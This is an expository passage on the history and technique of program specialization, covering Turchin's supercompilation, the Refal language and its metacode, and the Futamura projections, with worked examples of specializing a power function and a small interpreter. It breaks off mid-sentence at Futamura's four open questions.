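# Supercompilation, the Futamura projections and Turchin's metasystem transitions in computing

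## Programs that work on programs, and what Turchin meant by a metasystem transition

Supercompilation is a method by which one computer program rewrites another. The rewriting program, called a supercompiler, runs the other program on inputs whose values are still unknown, records the courses the computation could take, and builds a new program from that record. The Futamura projections, which the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura published in 1971, are three equations about a closely related method that adapts programs to partly known input. They show how a tool for doing this can also produce compilers. Both methods belong to metacomputation, or computation whose data are programs. Valentin Turchin, who invented supercompilation, wanted it to do more than make code faster. He regarded every case in which one program comes to control another as a metasystem transition, meaning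 the creation of a new level of control over a system that had been at the top. He believed that machine intelligence would depend on repeating that step mechanically.

Turchin (1931–2010) began as a physicist. He took three degrees in theoretical physics between 1952 and 1963 and worked on neutrons and solids. In 1964 he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where he designed Refal, a programming language built on pattern matching. He was also a dissident, and according to Cliff Joslyn's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin*, published by Principia Cybernetica, he lost his laboratory after his essay against totalitarianism circulated underground. He then founded the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International, lost his post in 1974, and was expelled from the Soviet Union with his family in 1977. He taught at the City College of New York from 1979 until he retired twenty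 years later. Turchin wrote *The Phenomenon of Science*, his book on metasystem transitions, around 1970, before he began working on supercompilation. Andrei Klimov, a researcher at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, dates that work from 1972 in *V.F. Turchin's Scientific Legacy and his Cybernetic Foundation of Mathematics* (2024). Klimov also recalls Turchin's view that a philosophy wins people over only by producing concrete scientific results, and supercompilation was meant to be one of them.

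### Interpreters, compilers and programs as data

A program is a text of instructions for turning inputs into an output. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) uses a small program as its running example, which raises a base to an exponent and so computes 9 from 3 and 2. Suppose this program is written in C, a language that people can read but a processor cannot execute directly. It can be run using either a compiler or an interpreter. A compiler translates the whole text into the processor's machine language, and the translated program then runs on its own. An interpreter is a program that takes both the C text and the numbers 3 and 2 as input, and carries out the text's instructions one by one to compute 9, without translating the text.

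Interpreting takes extra time because the interpreter has to analyse each instruction every time it reaches it. If a loop runs a thousand times, the interpreter analyses the same line a thousand times, identifying the operation and finding the variables before it does the arithmetic. A compiler does this analysis once, before the program starts. People still use interpreters because they are significantly easier to write than compilers, as Jones, Sestoft and Sondergaard noted in *MIX* (1989). A good deal of the research on program transformation grew out of the wish to write an interpreter and get the speed of a compiler.

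The interpreter and the compiler both treat the C program as data, reading its text as a payroll program reads a list of salaries. Computers allow this because they keep programs in the same memory as numbers, so any program can in principle take another as input or produce one as output. Turchin thought programmers had hardly begun to use this possibility. Klimov (2022), in *Why are partial evaluation and supercompilation still not widely used in practice?*, quotes him from 1971: "We must learn how to manipulate computer programs like we manipulate numbers in Fortran." Scientists of the time wrote their numerical calculations in Fortran, and adding two numbers in it took no thought.

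### Specialization, with the exponent fixed at 7

The simplest useful thing to do to a program, short of translating it, is to fix part of its input. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, describe it as splitting one computation into two. Let *p* be a program with inputs *d1* and *d2*. Ordinarily *p* runs on both together. Alternatively, a second program takes *p* and *d1* and constructs a new program *r*, and *r* then runs on *d2* alone:

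r = specialize(p, d1), and r(d2) = p(d1, d2) for every d2.

The program that performs the first step is called a specializer, and *r* is called the residual program. A partial evaluator is a specializer that precomputes whatever depends only on the known input.

The s-m-n theorem, a classical result in computability theory, guarantees that some such *r* always exists. It does not guarantee any gain in speed, since *r* may simply be *p* with *d1* stored beside it, and the definition leaves open how good *r* has to be. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), partial evaluation concerns the efficient implementation of the s-m-n property.

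The standard example is the power function. Put into plain notation, a version that Danvy and Goldberg (1997) give in *Partial Evaluation of the Euclidian Algorithm* runs as follows:

```
power(x, n):  if n = 0, the result is 1; otherwise it is loop(n)

loop(n):      if n is even,  (loop(n / 2))²
              if n = 1,      x
              otherwise,     x · (loop((n − 1) / 2))²
```

Now fix *n* at 7 and leave *x* unknown. A partial evaluator can decide every test, because each test looks only at *n*. Seven is not zero, not even and not 1, so the result is *x* times the square of loop(3). Three is not even and not 1 either, so loop(3) is *x* times the square of loop(1), and loop(1) is *x*. What remains is a single line:

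```
power7(x) = x · (x · x²)²
```

When *x* = 2, the successive values are 4, 8, 64 and 128, and each takes one multiplication. The table counts the operations each program performs to compute a seventh power, treating a squaring as one multiplication.

| Operation | General program, n = 7 | Residual program |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 4 | 4 |
| Tests on the exponent | 7 | 0 |
| Subtractions of 1 | 2 | 0 |
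| Halvings | 2 | 0 |
| Calls of the loop | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 4 |

The new program no longer performs fourteen of the eighteen operations. The specializer carried them out once, and did further work to write the new program. Specialization therefore saves work overall when somebody needs the seventh powers of many numbers. Williams and Perugini state the general condition, which is that a program runs repeatedly with some of its input constant.

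The four multiplications stay because they depend on *x*. Specializing power7 a second time would achieve nothing, since no known input is left. A less obvious limit appears with the exponent 15, where the same procedure yields six multiplications although five are enough (two to compute *x*³, two to square it twice and reach *x*¹², and one to multiply by *x*³). A partial evaluator of this kind will not find the shorter route, because it removes the bookkeeping around an algorithm without changing the algorithm itself.

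Some programs are hard to specialize even that much. Danvy and Goldberg's main subject is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which replaces the pair (*m*, *n*) by (*n* mod *m*, *m*) until the first number is zero. If *m* is 3 and *n* is unknown, one round moves the 3 into second place and puts an unknown remainder in the first, so the test for ending the loop now depends on an unknown number. Danvy and Goldberg solved this by proving that either number alone is enough to limit the number of rounds. Their program computes a limit of five rounds for 3 and writes the loop out five times, as a chain of remainders and tests. They said the chain may or may not run faster on modern hardware, though in their experience specialized code usually did. A person had to find the bound and restate the algorithm before the specializer could do anything with it.

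The Futamura projections start from the observation that an interpreter is also a program with two inputs, and that one of them, the program it interprets, often stays the same from run to run.

### Control of A = A′

Turchin used the general term "metasystem transition" for what happens when one program begins to operate on another. He and Joslyn define it in *The Metasystem Transition*, a page of Principia Cybernetica, the web project on cybernetic philosophy they founded in 1990. In their definition, a larger system S′ unites some number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and contains a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how many there are. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and the creation of S′ is a metasystem transition. S is the scope of the transition, and the number of copies is its scale. The scale can be as small as one, because Turchin and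 Joslyn count a new level of control as sufficient even when S has not multiplied.

They add a second formulation for systems whose inner structure nobody knows. If A is the activity at the top level of control, the transition creates a new activity A′, which consists in controlling A:

control of A = A′

Turchin first developed the idea for biological and social evolution, where his main examples were cells uniting in an organism and people in a society. The computing examples are easier to check. In a mechanical calculator, the top level of activity is the execution of the four arithmetic operations. John von Neumann's idea of keeping programs in memory as data added a level above that, the program, which determines the operations that the hardware executes. Fortran added a third level above the machine program, a translator that reads what the user has written and produces the machine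 program. Turchin and Joslyn don't count the human user as a level because the user stands above all of these.

People built every one of these levels, and counting them shows little about how useful each one is. The Fortran translator saved programmers an enormous amount of labour, but it didn't enable a computer to calculate anything that the same computer couldn't calculate before. Its control over the machine program is also rather loose, since it has no further role after writing the program.

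For program transformation Turchin used a stricter notion and a compact notation. Turchin (1993), in *Program transformation with metasystem transitions*, writes S2 > S1 when S2 "examines, controls, and manipulates" S1. A function F that works on data D stands in this relation to its data, F > D. A supercompiler, Scp for short, examines the workings of F for values of D that it does not know, finds a finite set of states and transitions that covers them all, and turns this model into a new program. Hence

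Scp > F > D.

In a definition Turchin wrote for computer science, which Klyuchnikov and Romanenko quote in *Towards Higher-Level Supercompilation*, the controlling mechanism also modifies and reproduces the systems below it.

### Why the controlled things should multiply

Turchin expected the level just below a new controller to grow. The argument appears in Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*, which he wrote with Joslyn and Francis Heylighen. Before a controller exists, trial and error can join only a few subsystems at a time, because the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to search. Once some combination works and a controller has emerged, more subsystems, and more kinds of them, become useful. Greater variety in turn makes refining the controller worthwhile. The two developments reinforce each other, so a small change sets off a rapid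 expansion, which slows when the system reaches a new equilibrium.

Stored programs fit the pattern well enough, since there was a reason to write many programs once a machine could take its instructions from memory. Turchin applied the same reasoning one level higher. If a program transformer can take other program transformers, and even itself, as data, then transformers become the penultimate level and should proliferate. Klimov reports that Turchin expected a burst of program analysis and transformation for this reason, and asks, half a century after the remark about Fortran, whether it has happened.

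This law doesn't specify the rate or size of the expansion, so it is compatible with a slow start. It also implies that growth at any one level ends in a new equilibrium, so continued growth would require further transitions.

### The stairway

Turchin called such a series the stairway effect. In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he pictures a small child at the bottom of a gigantic stone staircase. For years the child cannot get onto the first step. Once it has grown enough to climb that step, it can climb the entire staircase, because the other steps require no more ability than the first. His example from technology is toolmaking. Somebody makes a tool B to work on material A, then a tool C to make better tools of type B, then D to improve C, and can continue the series once they have learned the principle.

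Turchin added that the system undergoing these transitions must remain inside a broader one, which he called an ultrametasystem, and that the broader system must maintain the conditions that allow one step to follow another. For tools, the broader system is human production. The chain can go on as long as anyone likes because, in his words, "the human being remains the permanent moving force".

By 1993 he wanted the machine to supply that force. He described his formalism as allowing a "mechanical" way to repeat metasystem transitions, called the stairway effect the essence of evolution, and concluded that to make mechanical intelligence we must be able to make the transitions repeatedly "in the machine". The particular step he proposed was to place an interpreter, Int, between the supercompiler and the function. Because an interpreter is itself a function, a second one can go on top of the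 first, and so on without end:

Scp > Int > … > Int > F > D

Turchin had worked examples by hand in which using one interpreter allowed transformations that the supercompiler could not perform directly. He had only a conjecture that further metasystem transitions might do better still. He wrote that this was hard to check manually, and that nobody had yet coupled the existing supercompiler with an interpreter. His claim about what intelligence requires rests, in the 1993 paper, on the theory of evolution in the earlier book, with no separate argument about machines.

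The staircase picture is weak because it assumes that all the steps are the same height, so the child needs to grow only once. Nothing guarantees this for programs. Writing one more "Int >" at the front of a formula is easy, but the resulting tower may take far longer to process, or may produce the same program as the tower below it, much as a second specialization of power7 gives back power7. The question for Turchin's programme, and for the programs that came out of it, is therefore whether each new level of control makes the next one more powerful or whether progress stops after a few levels, and if so, why.

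## 1966–1977: Refal, a language made for manipulating programs

A tower such as Scp > Int > F > D can run only in a language in which a program can take another program apart and be taken apart by a third. Turchin had designed such a language, Refal, before he thought of supercompilation. Turchin (1986), in *The Concept of a Supercompiler*, explained that he designed Refal to make metasystem transitions formal enough for a computer to perform them and repeat them automatically as many times as necessary. He wrote that the supercompiler grew out of that philosophy and that using Refal suggested the idea.

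That is a recollection from twenty years later, and Andrei Klimov gives a different starting point. In *Заметки по докладу Александра Коновалова и по Рефалу* (2021), his notes on a seminar talk about the language, Klimov writes that Refal arose from an ambition to lead theoretical physics out of a "crisis". Physicists built their mathematical models and worked through them by hand, and getting from a model to a testable prediction took more and more work. Turchin wanted machines to do that work. The first task he programmed in Refal, in the mid-1960s on the Soviet M-20 computer, was processing polynomials and other formulas. I think the two accounts are compatible if "metaalgorithmic", Turchin's original word for the language, referred to work on formal languages of every kind, as Klimov takes it to have done, since these include both the formulas of physics and computer programs.

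### Uses in the Soviet Union

The fullest early description of Refal is *Базисный РЕФАЛ и его реализация на вычислительных машинах* ("Basic Refal and its implementation on computers"), a 1977 manual from TsNIPIASS, the institute for automated systems in construction where Turchin worked after 1974. The manual appeared without authors' names, but Turchin later listed seven, including himself. They dated the creation of Refal to 1965–1966. The first version was rather abstract and had features that made it hard to implement, so they simplified it, and by Turchin's account an efficient implementation followed in 1968. The name abbreviates the Russian for "recursive functions algorithmic language". They chose it after practice had shown how much of the programming consisted of recursive functions, functions defined in terms of themselves.

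By 1977 Refal ran on six types of Soviet computer. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Refal*, adapted from an article by Turchin, lists its uses as translation between programming languages and between natural languages, computer algebra, and theorem proving. Gusev (2020), in *РЕФАЛ-СЕРВЕР*, adds the modelling of complex electronic circuits. TsNIPIASS was interested in Refal for economic planning, where a task passed from the person who posed it to an algorithm designer and then to a programmer, with considerable difficulty at each handover. Refal could be used to define a small language in the planners' own terms, along with its translation into a form a computer could run.

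The manual also contains the idea that mattered to Turchin, that programmers should be able to apply a universal metalanguage (a language for describing other languages) to itself, to describe how to transform rules they have only just introduced. This is good evidence for the purpose Turchin gave in 1986, but weaker evidence that he had it in mind in 1966, because by 1977 he had been working on supercompilation for five years.

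### Expressions and sentences

TsNIPIASS classified programming languages by grammatical mood. A Fortran program is a series of orders, like imperative sentences, while a Refal program is a set of statements about what may replace what, like indicative sentences. The machine applies these statements wherever they fit. TsNIPIASS placed computers that accepted only orders at the level of animals.

The notation of the 1986 paper needs few kinds of sign:

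| Sign | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| A, +, 7 and so on | Symbols, the plain data |
| `( )` | Structure brackets, which group data |
| `s1`, `sx` | Symbol variables, each standing for exactly one symbol |
| `e1`, `ex` | Expression variables, each standing for any expression, even an empty one |
| `< >` | Activation brackets, which mark a function call still to be computed |

An expression is any string of these signs in which the brackets pair up. It is active if it contains activation brackets and passive otherwise. A sentence is an equation with a function call on the left and its replacement on the right. The right side may use only variables that occur on the left. A program is an ordered list of sentences.

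Two sentences are enough to define addition for numbers in unary notation, where 0 is zero, 01 is one and 011 is two:

```
1.  <+ (ex) 0>     =  ex
2.  <+ (ex) ey 1>  =  <+ (ex) ey> 1
```

An imaginary computer, the Refal machine, defines what such a program does. Its program field holds the sentences, which never change during a run, and its view field holds an expression without variables, which changes at every step. If that expression is passive, the machine stops, and the expression is the result. Otherwise the machine picks the leftmost function call that has no other call inside it and tries the sentences in order until the left side of one matches. It then replaces the call with the right side of that sentence, filling in the values that the variables took in the match. If no sentence matches, the machine stops abnormally.

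To add 01 and 011, the view field goes through these states:

```
<+ (01) 011>
<+ (01) 01> 1
<+ (01) 0> 1 1
0111
```

Sentence 1 does not fit the first line, because the bracket is followed by 011 rather than 0. Sentence 2 fits, with `ex` as 01 and `ey` as 01, so the machine moves the last 1 outside the activation brackets and leaves a smaller addition inside. It then repeats this step with `ey` as 0. Now sentence 1 fits, the call is replaced by 01, and the two 1s outside the brackets complete the answer, three.

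The view field is the entire state of the computation. The machine keeps no separate record of its place in the program, and no variable survives from one step to the next. A variable written in place of the unknown part of a state lets one expression describe many states. For example, `<+ (01) e1>` stands for every state in which the machine is about to add something to 1. Turchin called such an expression a configuration. Driving, the central operation of supercompilation, runs the machine on configurations.

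Turchin restricted the patterns in programs meant for transformation. A pattern may not contain the same expression variable twice, or two expression variables at the same bracket level, even if symbols separate them. The pattern `e1 + e2` breaks the second rule, and it matches a+b+c in two ways because `e1` can be either a or a+b. Under these restrictions, a pattern matches an expression in at most one way. Turchin named the restricted language strict Refal. Basic Refal, which programmers used, allows any pattern and resolves ambiguities by giving the leftmost expression variable the shortest possible value.

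### Metacode

Suppose a program P has to examine the configuration `<+ (01) e1>`. The configuration cannot be placed directly inside a call of P, because the view field cannot contain variables and the machine computes inner calls first, so it would attempt the addition before P received anything. P needs a description of the configuration that represents the variable and the call as inert data.

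Turchin's name for such a description was metacode. It is a mapping M from all expressions, including active ones and ones with variables, to expressions that contain only symbols and structure brackets. He set two requirements:

1. M(E₁E₂) = M(E₁)M(E₂). The code of two expressions written one after the other is the code of the first followed by the code of the second.
2. If E₁ ≠ E₂, then M(E₁) ≠ M(E₂). Different expressions have different codes.

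The first requirement lets a program cut and join encoded text at the same places as the text it represents. The second makes it possible to decode the result.

The metacode that Turchin used in Refal reserves one symbol, the asterisk. A symbol variable `sx` becomes `*SX`, an expression variable `ex` becomes `*EX`, and a pair of activation brackets becomes a pair of structure brackets with an asterisk in front. All other symbols and the structure brackets stay as they are. The right side of the second addition sentence therefore changes as follows:

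```
<+ (ex) ey> 1     becomes     *(+ (*EX) *EY) 1
```

P can now remove the final 1, as the addition program did with its own data, or find function calls by looking for an asterisk before a bracket.

An asterisk in ordinary data needs its own code, because otherwise the three data symbols `*EX` would have the same code as the variable `ex`. Turchin encoded the asterisk as `*V`, so `*EX` becomes `*VEX`.

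Turchin proved that metacode cannot change only variables and calls and leave all ordinary data alone, though that would be neater. Suppose that M leaves every data expression unchanged. For any expression with a variable in it, such as `ex`, the code M(ex) is a data expression, so M(M(ex)) = M(ex). This means `ex` and M(ex) have the same code, which breaks the second requirement because they are different expressions: only `ex` contains a variable.

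The proof doesn't use the first requirement, so the result isn't specific to Refal's strings. In *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation* (1996), Glück and Sørensen define metacoding independently of any particular language, as a mapping from different expressions to different data. The same argument applies to their definition, so some ordinary data must always change to make room for the codes.

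The consequence shows up when the transitions repeat. To place a further program over P, somebody must encode the text that P works on, which is already in code:

```
Original:       <+ (ex) ey> 1
Encoded once:   *(+ (*EX) *EY) 1
Encoded twice:  *V(+ (*VEX) *VEY) 1
```

Each further level adds one V for every asterisk, here three symbols, so growth is moderate. A code that replaced each symbol with two would also be reversible, but ten levels of it would multiply the number of symbols by 1,024. Turchin said that the most one could do was to minimize the effect on data, and he did this rather well by reserving a single symbol.

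The greater difficulty is keeping track of the levels. A program that processes `*VEX` must distinguish the code of some data from a variable that belongs two levels down, and a transformer that gets the level wrong will treat an unknown value as a constant. Glück and Sørensen considered the correct handling of metacode essential to self-application. In 1993 Turchin also described metavariables, an alternative that leaves the existing text unchanged and marks the new variables by level, but requires extending the language.

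### Refal against Lisp and Prolog

Lisp was an obvious alternative, since it too treats programs and data alike and already had a large following in artificial intelligence. Turchin conceded in 1986 that judgements about languages are very subjective, but he thought Refal was the best choice for the project. His first objection to Lisp was that it builds all data from pairs. The expression `sum 16 25 36` is a series of nested pairs, in which 16 is paired with a list that begins at 25, and so on. A program has to go past the other elements to reach 36. In Refal the same items form a plain string, which a program can process from either end.

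His second objection was that a Lisp variable can keep its value throughout a function or an entire program, whereas a Refal variable exists only within one sentence. This seems to me the stronger objection, because a supercompiler must record the complete state of a computation at every step, and Refal keeps that state in one visible expression.

Turchin also argued that patterns make programs shorter. His Lisp program for finding the elements common to two sets needs a separate function to test membership, while the Refal version consists of three sentences. But the Refal version finds an element anywhere in the second set by using a pattern with an expression variable on each side of that element. Strict Refal forbids such patterns, so another Refal program had to translate the code into strict Refal before the supercompiler could accept it. The example supports Refal as a language for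 people to write in, but is little evidence of its merits as a language for programs to transform.

Prolog, a language for logic programming, also relies on patterns, but Turchin complained that its execution is hard to follow. A Refal step is final, and the call disappears once a sentence has replaced it. A Prolog program may have to go back and try another rule, so its execution moves around a tree with repeated returns. Both sides of a Prolog match can also contain variables. Turchin concluded that Prolog was "hardly the best choice" for analysing algorithmic processes. Proietti and Pettorossi nonetheless developed a method for Prolog that Turchin, by 1993, was describing as an exact analogue of supercompilation.

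### What the choice cost

Refal's rich patterns turned out to complicate the program manipulation the language was designed for. Konovalov (2021), in *Introduction to the Refal programming language*, gives several examples, including a program that tests whether two expressions are equal. Its input is the symbol A followed by an unknown string *x*, to be compared with *x* followed by A. The two are equal when *x* is empty, A, AA, and so on forever, so a supercompiler that tries to list the cases for this single step gets an infinite tree.

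To generalize two expressions, a supercompiler must find the narrowest pattern that covers both. This is also difficult, because more than one pattern can qualify. Konovalov gives a pair of short expressions for which three patterns qualify equally, so the supercompiler must choose among them.

Strict Refal excludes the infinite case because an expression variable may not occur twice in a pattern. It also suits Turchin's purpose because the result of driving a strict program can itself be written in strict Refal. Konovalov notes that this is not true of the full language of Refal-5, a later dialect. The first four Refal supercompilers, built between 1981 and 1999, therefore worked on strict Refal or parts of it.

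Even the strict language remained more complicated than the method required. Glück and Sørensen wrote their own supercompiler for a small functional language in which every data constructor has a fixed number of parts, there is only one kind of variable, and patterns match only one level deep. They reported that this simplified driving and generalization considerably. Later researchers also moved to simpler languages like this one.

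Glück and Sørensen observed in 1996 that supercompilation had been tied to Refal from its inception and had found no recognition outside a small circle of experts. It is hard to tell how much the tie to Refal explains the lack of recognition. Western readers had to learn an unfamiliar programming language before they could judge the method, but the early papers were also in Russian, and Turchin's emigration interrupted the work. Slow execution is a less convincing explanation. Klimov says that ordinary techniques make Refal about as fast as other languages, and denies that Turchin invented supercompilation to make up for Refal's slowness. He suggests instead that Refal had real advantages from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that other languages later adopted many of them. Haskell and Erlang, for example, both have pattern matching.

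Refal split into dialects. Konovalov's chronology begins with Basic Refal in 1974, followed by Refal-2, Refal-5, Refal-6 and Refal Plus. Refal-5, from the 1980s, was the last dialect Turchin developed, according to *Сборник трудов по функциональному языку программирования Рефал* (2014), a collection edited by Andrei Nemytykh. The most clearly maintained dialect is Refal-5λ, which dates from 2016 and comes from Bauman Moscow State Technical University. It accepts Refal-5 programs and runs on Windows, Linux and macOS.

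Refal-5λ's *Introduction in language* shows how priorities have shifted since Refal-5. The new dialect lets programmers define functions inside other functions, which Refal-5 did not, because Turchin wanted a language simple enough for people to work out its transformations with pen and paper. The 2018 English version of the manual lists three Refal-5 functions that did not yet work in the new dialect: `Up` and `Dn`, which move expressions in and out of metacode, and `Ev-met`, which evaluates them there.

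## 1971–1980: How specializing an interpreter yields a compiler

By 1970 programmers could use compiler-compilers, programs that produce a compiler from a description of a programming language. The description had to specify how to translate each construct of the language. Yoshihiko Futamura, a researcher at Hitachi's Central Research Laboratory in Tokyo, thought an interpreter would be easier to write. Describing a translation requires separating what happens during translation from what happens later, when the translated program runs. Writing an interpreter doesn't require this distinction, because an interpreter does everything while the program runs. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a revised reprint of his 1971 paper, proposed that people write the interpreter and use a specializer to turn it into a compiler.

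### The specializer equation and Kleene's theorem

With spec for the specializer, p for the program, x for the known input and y for the rest, the condition that every specializer must meet fits on one line:

spec(p, x)(y) = p(x, y)

On the left, spec(p, x) is a program text, and the second pair of brackets denotes running that text on y. Futamura's paper starts from the same equation but writes the specializer as α. Substituting particular programs for p, x and y gives the three projections.

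The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the s-m-n theorem in 1938. As Sestoft and Søndergaard (2024), in *The Genesis of Mix*, explain, it is enough to hardwire the known values k₁, …, kₘ into a function f with m + n inputs:

g(y₁, …, yₙ) = f(k₁, …, kₘ, y₁, …, yₙ)

The new program is no faster than the old one, yet it satisfies the specializer equation. Anything that follows from the equation alone therefore also holds for a specializer that saves no time.

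Futamura also wanted the specializer to compute in advance as much as the known input allows, which shortens later runs, and to avoid computing things that those runs would never have needed, which shortens the specialization. He illustrated the trade-off with the function f(x, y) = x(x² + x + y + 1) + y², with x fixed at 1. Each evaluation of the original takes four additions and three multiplications. The specialized version, 1·(3 + y) + y², takes two of each, including an unnecessary multiplication by 1. This saves three operations for each value of y, but the specializer has to perform those three itself, along with other work, so specializing for a single value of y always loses time.

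### An interpreter for three instructions

Interpreters offer much larger savings. Take a language that works on two numbers, *n* and *a*, and has three instructions. `double` doubles *a*, `down` subtracts 1 from *n*, and `back j` returns to instruction number *j* if *n* is still above 0. When the instructions run out, the result is *a*. Here is a program in this language:

```
1   double
2   down
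3   back 1
```

For *n* = 3 and *a* = 5 it doubles 5 three times and gives 40. An interpreter for the language needs a counter *k* to keep its place in the source program:

```
int(source, n, a):
     k := 1
L:   if source has no instruction k, the result is a
     look up instruction k of source, and
        if it is "double":    a := 2·a;    k := k + 1;   go to L
        if it is "down":      n := n − 1;  k := k + 1;   go to L
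        otherwise ("back j"): if n > 0 then k := j, else k := k + 1;   go to L
```

Now give a specializer the interpreter and the source program, but leave *n* and *a* unknown. The algorithm in Futamura's paper would proceed roughly like this:

1. It sets *k* to 1 and records that it has reached L with this value. It can find out for itself that instruction 1 exists and is `double`. It cannot double an unknown number, so it copies `a := 2·a` into the new program.
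2. With *k* at 2 it finds `down` and copies `n := n − 1`.
3. With *k* at 3 it finds `back 1`. The test on *n* depends on an unknown number, so the specializer copies the test and follows both outcomes.
4. If *n* is above 0, *k* becomes 1 again. According to the record, the specializer has already dealt with L for *k* = 1, so it writes a jump to the code it produced then.
5. If *n* is 0, *k* becomes 4. The source has no instruction 4, so the specializer copies `the result is a` and stops.

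The residual program contains neither the source program nor the counter:

```
target(n, a):
M:   a := 2·a
     n := n − 1
     if n > 0, go to M
     the result is a
```

The table counts the operations for *n* = 3, leaving out jumps.

| Operation | Interpreter | Residual program |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of *a* | 3 | 3 |
| Subtractions from *n* | 3 | 3 |
| Tests of *n* | 3 | 3 |
| Tests for the end of the source | 10 | 0 |
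| Instruction look-ups | 9 | 0 |
| Tests for the kind of instruction | 15 | 0 |
| Settings of *k* | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 9 |

For any positive *n*, the interpreter performs 17*n* + 2 operations and the residual program 3*n*, so the speedup approaches a factor of 5.7 as *n* grows. The specializer carried out 17 of the bookkeeping operations in advance, while the interpreter repeats 14 of them on every pass through the loop. A single long run can therefore save more work than specialization took, which was not possible in the arithmetic example. Futamura expected compiling to be worthwhile if the source program contained loops or recursive calls, or if people ran it on many inputs.

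The fourth step is essential, because without the record the specializer would follow the loop forever. Even with the record, it can fail to stop. Suppose the interpreter set *a* to 1 at the start instead of receiving it as input. The value of *a* would then be available to the specializer, which could do the doubling in advance. It would reach L with *k* = 1 and *a* = 1, then with *a* = 2, then with *a* = 4, and the values would never repeat. The residual program would be infinite, although the original finishes for every *n*. Futamura described such cases and thought that writing the interpreter carefully could avoid them. The remedy in this example is to treat *a* as unknown on purpose, which discards some information but lets the specializer stop.

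### The three projections by substitution

The example is an instance of the first Futamura projection. Write d for the data of the source program, here the pair *n* and *a*:

```
target = spec(int, source)

target(d)  =  spec(int, source)(d)
           =  int(source, d)              (specializer equation)
           =  the output of source for d
```

The interpreter and the source program are known, and the data are unknown. Since target gives the right output and is written in the interpreter's language rather than the source program's, spec has acted as a compiler. This is the projection that has since reached industry, in systems such as Oracle's GraalVM.

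To compile a second source program, someone has to run spec on the same interpreter again. But spec is itself a program with two inputs, and one of them, int, stays the same. That makes spec a candidate for specialization, provided that its author wrote it in the language it can process. The second projection puts spec in the place of p, int in the place of x and source in the place of y:

```
compiler = spec(spec, int)

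compiler(source)  =  spec(spec, int)(source)
                  =  spec(int, source)    (specializer equation)
                  =  target
```

Now the texts of the specializer and the interpreter are known, and the source program is unknown. The data d are not used until someone runs the target program. The outer copy of spec runs and takes the text of the inner copy as input, which must be encoded, for example in Turchin's metacode.

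There is real work to save here. To compile the three-line program above, spec meets 20 operations of the interpreter and must decide for each whether it depends only on known data. The answer is yes 17 times and no three times. But these answers follow from the text of the interpreter, whatever the source program may be. Testing for `double` never requires the data, and doubling *a* always does. A good specializer can therefore settle the matter once, when it knows int but not yet source. Tidied up by hand, its output might look like this:

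```
compiler(source):
     write "target(n, a):"
     for each instruction of source, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, …:
        write the label "Mk:", and then
        if it is "double":     write "a := 2·a"
        if it is "down":       write "n := n − 1"
        otherwise ("back j"):  write "if n > 0, go to Mj"
     write "the result is a"
```

This is the sort of compiler a person would write. For the example, it produces the target program above, apart from some spare labels. Nobody had to describe the translation, because all the code the compiler generates comes from the interpreter.

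Producing compilers for several languages means running spec(spec, int) with one interpreter after another, and this time the specializer is the input that stays the same. The third projection puts spec in the places of both p and x, and int in the place of y:

```
generator = spec(spec, spec)

generator(int)  =  spec(spec, spec)(int)
                =  spec(spec, int)        (specializer equation)
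                =  compiler
```

At this point only the text of the specializer is known, not the interpreter. To add an instruction `triple`, the designer of the small language adds one line to the interpreter and runs the generator again to get a compiler that handles it. UT Austin's *Futamura Projections*, a lecture page based on the textbook by Jones and colleagues, derives the equations by the same kind of substitution.

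The same method works for programs other than interpreters. Using spec to specialize itself to the power function from the first section produces a program that takes an exponent, such as 7, and writes power7. This program is a generating extension of the power function, just as a compiler is a generating extension of an interpreter. Grobauer and Yang (2000), in *The Second Futamura Projection for Type-Directed Partial Evaluation*, point out that a partial evaluator together with a program is already a generating extension in a trivial sense. Specializing the partial evaluator to that program often gives a more efficient one.

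The equations also limit what each projection can speed up. The compiler from the second projection outputs exactly the program that spec(int, source) would have output, and the generator from the third outputs exactly the compiler that spec(spec, int) would have output. The first projection can therefore make a source program run faster, but the second can only make compiling faster, and the third can only make the production of compilers faster. The target program of the example still takes nine operations however many times spec is applied to itself. Kleene's hardwiring specializer also satisfies all three equations, but its "compiler" only attaches the source program to a copy of the interpreter, so the target still takes 53 operations.

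A program can process itself without creating a paradox. Sestoft and Søndergaard consider a program M that runs any program P on P's own text, outputs 1 if the result is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. If M produced an output when run on itself, that output would have to be 0 exactly when it was 1. But M never produces one, because it must first run M on M, which requires running M on M again, without end. Sestoft and Søndergaard also mention harmless cases that were familiar by 1971. Corrado Böhm's 1952 doctoral thesis contained a compiler written in the language it translated, and a group at MIT wrote such a compiler for Lisp in 1962.

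### What Futamura had in 1971

Futamura's 1971 paper contains only two of the three equations usually dated to that year. It derives the target program α(int, s′) and the compiler α(α, int), but not α(α, α). Futamura cited earlier work on partial evaluation by Lionel Lombardi, who had advocated it for Lisp with Bertram Raphael in 1964, and believed that his own contribution was to apply it to a compiler-compiler.

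Futamura had also programmed a partial evaluator. *Welcome to Yoshihiko Futamura's Website* lists the printout of its test runs from 24 August 1969. By the time of the paper he had a Lisp version that nearly matched his algorithm, and he had applied it to an interpreter for Lisp's "program feature", which lets programmers write assignments, labels and jumps as in Algol. He reported that this had generated a compiler. He probably meant that the partial evaluator and the interpreter together did a compiler's job, as in the first projection, since Sestoft and Søndergaard found no partial evaluator that had usefully processed itself before 1984.

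The paper's only sample of compiled code is a program that reverses a list. It consists of nine short functions, g1 to g9, several of which only call the next one, and g9 calls g4 to repeat the loop. The source program's labels and jumps are gone, so the method worked on the part of the language that the interpreter covered. But the compiled functions still call `eval`, Lisp's own interpreter, in five places, and in three places they search for a variable by name. Futamura gave no running times for the compiled program.

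The paper also raises a practical problem with interpreters that print messages or read input. A specializer that executes everything it can would print the interpreter's error messages during specialization, when no error has occurred. Futamura answered that someone must mark such operations so that the specializer does not execute them.

He ended with four questions that he could not answer clearly:

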